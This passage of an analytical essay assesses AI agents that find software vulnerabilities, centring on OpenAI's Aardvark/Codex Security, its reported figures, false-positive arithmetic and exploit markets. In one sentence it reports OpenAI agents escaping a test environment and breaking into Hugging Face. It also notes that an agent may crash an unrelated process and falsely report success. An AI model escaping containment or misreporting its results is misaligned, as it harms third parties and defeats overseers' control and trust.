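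A more precise objection is that agents can verify some kinds of flaw more easily than others. An agent hunting for memory errors gets a clear answer, because the program either crashes or it doesn't. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, contrasts this with flaws such as a customer being able to open another customer's invoice. Nothing crashes, and the agent can't know that the access is wrong unless it knows what the business intended. If its attack fails, it can't tell whether the flaw was imaginary or the attack was badly built. The agent may even crash an unrelated process and report success. Czarniak also warns that a model can notice dangerous input on line 10 and lose track of the check on line 500. Czarniak works for Mandiant, which sells human-led reviews of this kind, but the distinction is sound. Agents aren't limited to crashes, since Carlini's scripts found a flaw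 in the publishing system Ghost that let visitors tamper with database queries, but an agent can also test for that kind of flaw by trying the attack.

The essay's judgement was therefore soon outdated for memory errors and other flaws with a testable result. It remains fair for flaws that depend on how a particular company has set up its systems and what it wants them to do.

### Flaws that sit in no single line

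Aitel and Geer doubted that it made sense to ask a model for the faulty line. Their example was Spectre, a processor flaw made public in 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but running the instructions has already changed which data is in its fast memory. An attacker can measure how long later memory reads take and infer secrets from the differences. Each part works as designed, and the leak comes from the combination. Aitel and Geer suggested asking models for inputs that defeat a program's logic, which would test whether the models understand the whole system.

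Aaron Portnoy, an early organiser of the hacking contest Pwn2Own, doubts that models can come up with anything like Spectre. In the summary of Three Buddy Problem's *Aaron Portnoy on Pwn2Own, the End of Easy Bugs, and AI-Fueled Offense* (2026), the hosts paraphrase his view as saying that models can "take out the trash" but not invent the next such class of bug.

Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, argues that most of the work never required a new class of bug. He estimates that researchers spend about 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous jigsaw puzzles. For example, people who attacked browsers once had to learn how font libraries arrange data in memory, only because fonts gave them a reliable way to take control. A model's training already covers the documented classes of bug and a great deal of source code. A model also doesn't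 get bored, which helps because the most damaging flaws Ptacek found tended to be the dull ones.

These positions are compatible because Portnoy is talking about invention and Ptacek about the bulk of the work. Ptacek also reports a similar doubt from the best researcher he knows, who expects agents to produce variations on documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and models may not be able to reconstruct them.

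One of AISLE's earlier finds in OpenSSL falls between the two. The library's code for a Chinese signature standard, SM2, gave correct answers on certain ARM processors, but the time it took varied with the secret key. An attacker could in principle have recovered the key by timing many signatures remotely. AISLE notes that the code's correctness had hidden the leak. Timing leaks are a well-known class of flaw, so finding one isn't the invention Portnoy has in mind. But it does suggest that an AI system can find a flaw that people would miss if they only checked whether each line does its job, which was the difficulty the essay raised.

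### When every patch is a disclosure

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anyone who compares the patched `greet` with the old version can see that long names were a problem. Aitel and Geer wrote that N-days used to fade into the background, and predicted that automated analysis would make every patch in effect a public announcement of the flaw. Their account of the past is too optimistic. In their own example of a vulnerability race, teams around the world rushed in 2021 to patch or exploit flaws that Microsoft had disclosed in its Exchange mail server. AI makes it easier to compare patched and unpatched code, and lets attackers do so for obscure software as well.

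Mandiant's 2026 figure for mean time-to-exploit, which Czarniak cites, has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins on average a week before the patch exists. Zero-day attacks pull that average below zero. The figure doesn't test the prediction directly because it can't show how long attackers need once they have a patch to study.

A case from August suggests that attackers may not need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about, and his own agents found the exploit from that before the public fix was available. Open-source projects normally keep a flaw secret under an embargo while they prepare the fix, and even a vague warning could now defeat that. This goes further than the essay's prediction, though Madhavapeddy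 is an expert and it is a single case. In November, Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reported that both state-backed hackers and cybercrime groups were adopting systems of several AI agents to speed up their intrusions.

Faster exploitation hurts most where patching is slow. Browsers update themselves, but as Ptacek points out, someone may have to drive to a hospital or a regional bank to update its routers and printers. Skilled attackers used to ignore such equipment because it wasn't worth their time, but that no longer protects it now that agents can do the work.

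Some organisations have responded by hiding their code. Britain's National Health Service closed its open-source repositories after receiving AI-assisted vulnerability reports. The Government Digital Service then advised public bodies to keep code open by default, since closing it adds cost and reduces outside scrutiny. Hiding source code may also give little protection, because agents can analyse compiled programs without it.

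### Decisions that people cannot follow

The essay's last warning is about AI systems that choose their own goals, rewrite code and decide which threats matter. Aitel and Geer call the result "losing the plot". People would have to ask why an AI regarded a behaviour as a bug, as well as why it fixed it, and they might not be able to understand the answer. Aitel and Geer offer no experiment or case to support this forecast.

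Maintainers partly get around the problem by demanding results they can check themselves. SQLite's developers refuse code written by agents, but they accept agents' bug reports that include a test reproducing the bug. A developer can run the test without knowing how the model arrived at it. OpenSSL did accept five of AISLE's patches, after people on both sides had reviewed them. Such checks work less well when an agent is acting on live systems and nobody reviews each step. Willison recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

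Aitel and Geer recommend that governments replace periodic audits with continuous monitoring by AI. They want software to have provenance records, modelled on existing lists of a program's components, that show which models, prompts and datasets went into the code. They also want stricter rules for AI-written code in high-impact systems, and they want governments to build the means to assess AI-found vulnerabilities quickly and train their own security staff. They don't specify which agency would do this or who would pay. Provenance records would help an investigator trace faulty code to the model that wrote it, but wouldn't show why the model produced it. Czarniak more concretely advises companies to log everything an agent does, and to give each agent its own narrow permissions and a person who is accountable for it.

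The essay doesn't discuss who should be allowed to use the most capable models, which became a central policy dispute in 2026. For nearly three weeks that summer, the US government pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, according to *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026). The Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions. Years earlier, while still at Immunity, Aitel wrote an article on AI export controls for the Council on Foreign Relations, urging the government to assess how its past technology controls had worked before it wrote new ones.

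## Aardvark and Codex Security: the claims put into a product

At the end of October 2025, OpenAI launched Aardvark, an agent that searches a project's code for vulnerabilities, tries to trigger them and proposes patches. It first ran on GPT-5 and was available only to selected customers as a private test. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* lists Aitel as one of eight contributors. In March 2026 the company renamed the product Codex Security, after its coding agent Codex, and opened it to several kinds of paid ChatGPT account as a research preview.

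### From threat model to pull request

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every version, and each saved change is a commit. Suppose the server that contains `greet` rejects names longer than 50 characters, and a programmer deletes that check while tidying up another file. The commit doesn't touch `greet`, so a reviewer who reads only the changed lines may see nothing wrong.

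When a team connects a repository, Aardvark first reads all of it and writes a threat model, a description of what the program is meant to do and protect. For this server, the threat model should record that names come from strangers on the network. Aardvark also searches the project's history for existing flaws. It then compares each new commit with the threat model and the rest of the code, so it could notice that the deleted check was the only protection for `greet`. It explains the suspected flaw step by step and annotates the code.

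Next, Aardvark tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. In this example, it would build the server and send it a long name. Codex then writes a patch, and Aardvark scans it. A person reviews the patch and can turn it into a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project. Aardvark writes and runs tests but doesn't rely on fuzzing.

The 2026 version lets users edit the threat model. If only a trusted program inside the company can send names to the server, the team can say so, and the tool should treat the flaw as less serious. It can also learn when users change a finding's severity. OpenAI promises sandbox tests only "where possible", so some findings presumably reach users untested. The tool can test flaws in the running system only if a team first gives it an environment tailored to the project.

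Much of this matches advice that Aitel had already given. He argued in 2024 that a bug finder has to work out the intentions and assumptions behind code, which the threat model covers. The sandbox tests suspected flaws with real inputs, as he had recommended in 2023, and helps to separate hazards from risks. Checking each commit as it arrives also shows which change introduced a flaw, information he had found missing from test data in March 2025. But the match is no evidence that Aitel chose the design, because OpenAI doesn't say who designed which part and others had similar ideas. Vulnhuntr also began by summarising what a project was for, and Big Sleep also ran code to test suspected flaws.

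Aitel's own account of Aardvark's origins is loose. In a job advertisement posted in January 2026, he compared hackers experimenting with language models to the turkey vultures over Miami Beach, which learn the air currents by spending a long time in them. He wrote that software analysis was becoming continuous, with tools that moved through systems "accumulating intuition", and that Aardvark grew out of this environment. He had also wanted intuition from a bug finder in 2023, but the advertisement includes no test of whether Aardvark has it.

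### What OpenAI's figures measure

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that Aardvark had found 92% of the flaws in its "golden" repositories, test projects containing both previously known vulnerabilities and planted ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many flaws there were or how many false reports the tool made. The model's training data may have included descriptions of the known flaws, as with CORVIDCALL's examples. Planted flaws avoid that problem but may not resemble natural mistakes, and OpenAI gives no separate rate for them.

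The March 2026 figures come from outside customers' code. In 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or roughly one critical finding for every 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding for every 114. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these findings users confirmed as vulnerabilities. It presents the rarity of critical findings as a sign that the tool produces little noise, but the tool would also report few if it missed most critical flaws.

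OpenAI also said that false-positive rates had fallen by more than half across all repositories during the test period. It said findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%, and in one case the noise from repeated scans of the same repository had fallen by 84%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how accurate the tool was before or after these improvements.

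The CVEs are stronger evidence, because people outside OpenAI usually have to accept that a flaw is real before it gets one. OpenAI counted ten in October and 14 in March, "with dual reporting on two". Its list has 16 identifiers, perhaps because it includes two flaws that someone else also reported. Seven of the 16 are in a single project, Thorium, a platform for analysing suspicious files.

Three of the flaws on the list are memory errors in the encryption library GnuTLS. Another, in Thorium, left old login sessions open after a user changed their password, so an intruder who was already logged in could have stayed logged in. This flaw doesn't cause a crash, and to find it the tool has to apply the rule that a new password should end old sessions. That rule is common in security, so it is easier for a model to learn than one company's private rules.

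Two entries, CVE-2025-15467 and CVE-2025-11187, are OpenSSL flaws that are also among the 12 AISLE found. CVE-2025-15467, a buffer overflow, was the most serious of the 12. The overlap is further evidence that different AI systems tend to find the same bugs.

Other finds are harder to assess. Inside OpenAI, the tool found a critical authentication flaw that crossed the boundary between customers, and the security team patched it within hours. *The AI That Found A Bug In The World's Most Audited Code* (2025), an interview with Matt Knight of OpenAI, discusses a significant bug in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. OpenAI lists OpenSSH among the projects to which it reported critical vulnerabilities, but none of the 16 CVE identifiers is for an OpenSSH bug. The bug may still be real, since not every fix gets a CVE.

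### Why a finding needs testing

The missing false-positive rate matters because most commits are harmless. OpenAI says that around 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, so 120 out of 10,000 would be flawed and 9,880 sound. If the tool finds 92% of the flawed ones, it makes about 110 correct reports. The number of false reports depends on how often it flags a sound commit, and the rates in this table are assumptions.

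| Assumed false-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 | 494 | 18% |
| 2.5% | 110 | 247 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 110 | 10 | 92% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 2.5% still leaves developers with more than two false reports for every true one. But OpenAI may be using "false-positive rate" to mean the share of reports that are wrong. Halving that share from the first row's 82% to 41% would leave about 76 false reports.

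Validation could move a tool from the first row to the last. Suppose the sandbox test rules out 98% of the false reports but also fails to trigger 10% of the real flaws. If the tool then drops everything it couldn't trigger, developers receive 99 true reports and about ten false ones. They have 109 reports to read instead of 604, but they don't hear about 11 real flaws. Most teams would probably accept that trade, though the lost flaws would tend to be the ones that need special hardware, rare timing or knowledge of what the business intended.

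Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% may be too high if the tool is looking only for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's 1.2% refers to bugs, and many bugs have no effect on security. If only one commit in 1,000 introduces a vulnerability, then in 10,000 commits the tool will find about nine of the ten vulnerabilities and make ten false reports, so more than half of its reports will be wrong.

Maintainers saw the effects of skipping this step in 2025, when people would tell a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report. Most of these reports described flaws that nobody could reproduce, according to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*. They flooded the programs that pay for bug reports. ISRG's *vulns and llms*, an essay on how models have changed the field, says that by 2026 a model's report probably pointed to a real bug, but that models still often misjudged how severe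 or exploitable it was. OpenAI's claim about exaggerated severity therefore matters as much to users as its claim about false positives.

### Patching, penetration tests and the price of exploits

About two weeks after Aardvark's launch, Aitel (2025) told the Dailydave list in *Defense ?* that a big part of him thought "you're just not going to patch your way out". He considered rewriting every Linux program in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, but doubted that anyone could find a team to maintain the result. He wondered whether people would instead have to rebuild how they make software, with a language model as the intermediary for everything.

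If Aardvark catches a flaw in a new commit before release, users never need a patch for it. Older flaws still need patches and can create a lot of work, as the delay to PostgreSQL 19 showed. OpenAI expected its tool to add to that work and chose not to set rigid deadlines for maintainers to fix the flaws it reports. This puts less pressure on maintainers but may leave users exposed for longer.

In *Re: Defense ?*, Alfonso De Gregorio (2025) replied to Aitel that clever technology wasn't enough and that liability rules for insecure software had to change first. He also thought that people should stay involved in automated work, and that the supply of skilled people would not grow as fast as the amount of software exposed to attack. This is a problem for Aardvark too, because every patch ends with human review.

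When Aitel appeared on Three Buddy Problem on 31 October 2025, the hosts pressed him on human review, privacy, development budgets and the market for zero-days. They also asked how often companies should commission penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break into a running system. A tool that checks every commit weakens the case for an annual source code review, but it is less able to replace a penetration test, which can also reveal stolen passwords and badly configured servers.

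Agents had also begun to do penetration tests. Earlier that month, Aitel had reported on the Offensive AI Conference in San Diego, where Jason Garman and Aaron Brown presented Cyber-AutoAgent, a freely available tool that attacks web applications. He recommended installing it. The developers said it matched or beat the score that XBOW, another maker of automated testers, had published for its own test set. Aitel prefaced this with "(they claim)" and added that XBOW's number was surely very out of date.

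He had no such reservation about the zero-day in a consumer device that Peng and Laflamme demonstrated there, which fits his and Geer's view that zero-days are the better test. But the conference didn't record its talks, so outsiders would find it hard to judge how much of the search the model had done.

The zero-day market came up again in April 2026, when the podcast interviewed Mark Dowd, director of the offensive research company Vigilant Labs. According to the summary in Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026), Dowd thought the threat from "Mark Dowd in a box", an AI that could do his job, was overhyped. The discussion of whether AI would turn zero-days into a cheap commodity distinguished between high-end and low-end vendors.

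That distinction makes sense, because one flaw may be enough to take over a cheap router, but a modern phone usually requires a chain of exploits, each of which gets past a different defence. AI can make every link cheaper to build, but it can also help defenders, who break the whole chain if they patch any link. Suppose a chain has four links and defenders have a 5% chance of patching each one in a given month. The chain then has about a 19% chance of failing that month, or about 34% if AI raises the chance per link to 10%. Exploits could become cheaper to make but stop working sooner, so their price could rise or fall.

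The high end of the exploit market had not obviously collapsed by late 2026. In November, according to Security Conversations' *Ryan Naraine*, Bruce Dang of Calif explained on the podcast why the company refuses to sell a $50 million iPhone exploit chain. The hosts had discussed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and the cost of 948 Linux exploits in the previous episode, according to Security Conversations' listing. But one valuation of an unsold chain is weak evidence about a secretive market, and Dowd has as much commercial interest in the value of human exploit developers as Aitel has in the value of models.

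### The reverse CTF

When Codex Security opened to subscribers in March 2026, Aitel invited the Dailydave list to beat it in a "reverse ctf", in which readers would plant a flaw and the tool would look for it. In a common form of capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, hackers look for flaws that the organisers have planted. Each entry had to be a commit to a repository that Codex Security was monitoring, and the flaw had to be one that was realistically exploitable and that a human could spot. Aitel said he would think of a prize later.

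A successful entry would show a flaw that the tool can miss and a person could catch. The golden repositories are less suited to revealing such flaws, because their testers can plant only the ones they think of. The list's readers have spent years finding mistakes that others overlooked. The contest also resembles a real attack in which a contributor hides a flaw in a harmless-looking change.

The contest would not produce a detection rate, because readers would probably post only the flaws that the tool missed, and Aitel would also need to count the ones it caught. It would not measure false positives either, since nobody would enter a harmless commit.

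A single miss might also be bad luck. In Heelan's experiment, o3 missed a known flaw in most of its runs, so a fair test would scan each entry several times. Someone would also have to decide whether a human could have spotted the flaw, and the person who wrote it is a poor judge because they already know where it is. It would be better to give the same commit to reviewers who don't know what it contains, which would also allow the comparison of human and AI that Aitel said he wanted.

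The index of Dailydave (2026) shows no reply to the invitation by the end of March. The list had only three posts that quarter, all by Aitel. The February one, Aitel's *RE//verse, DistrictCon, an Anole Friend* (2026), advertised a conference and didn't mention AI. With so little traffic on the list, the lack of entries is weak evidence that the tool is hard to fool.
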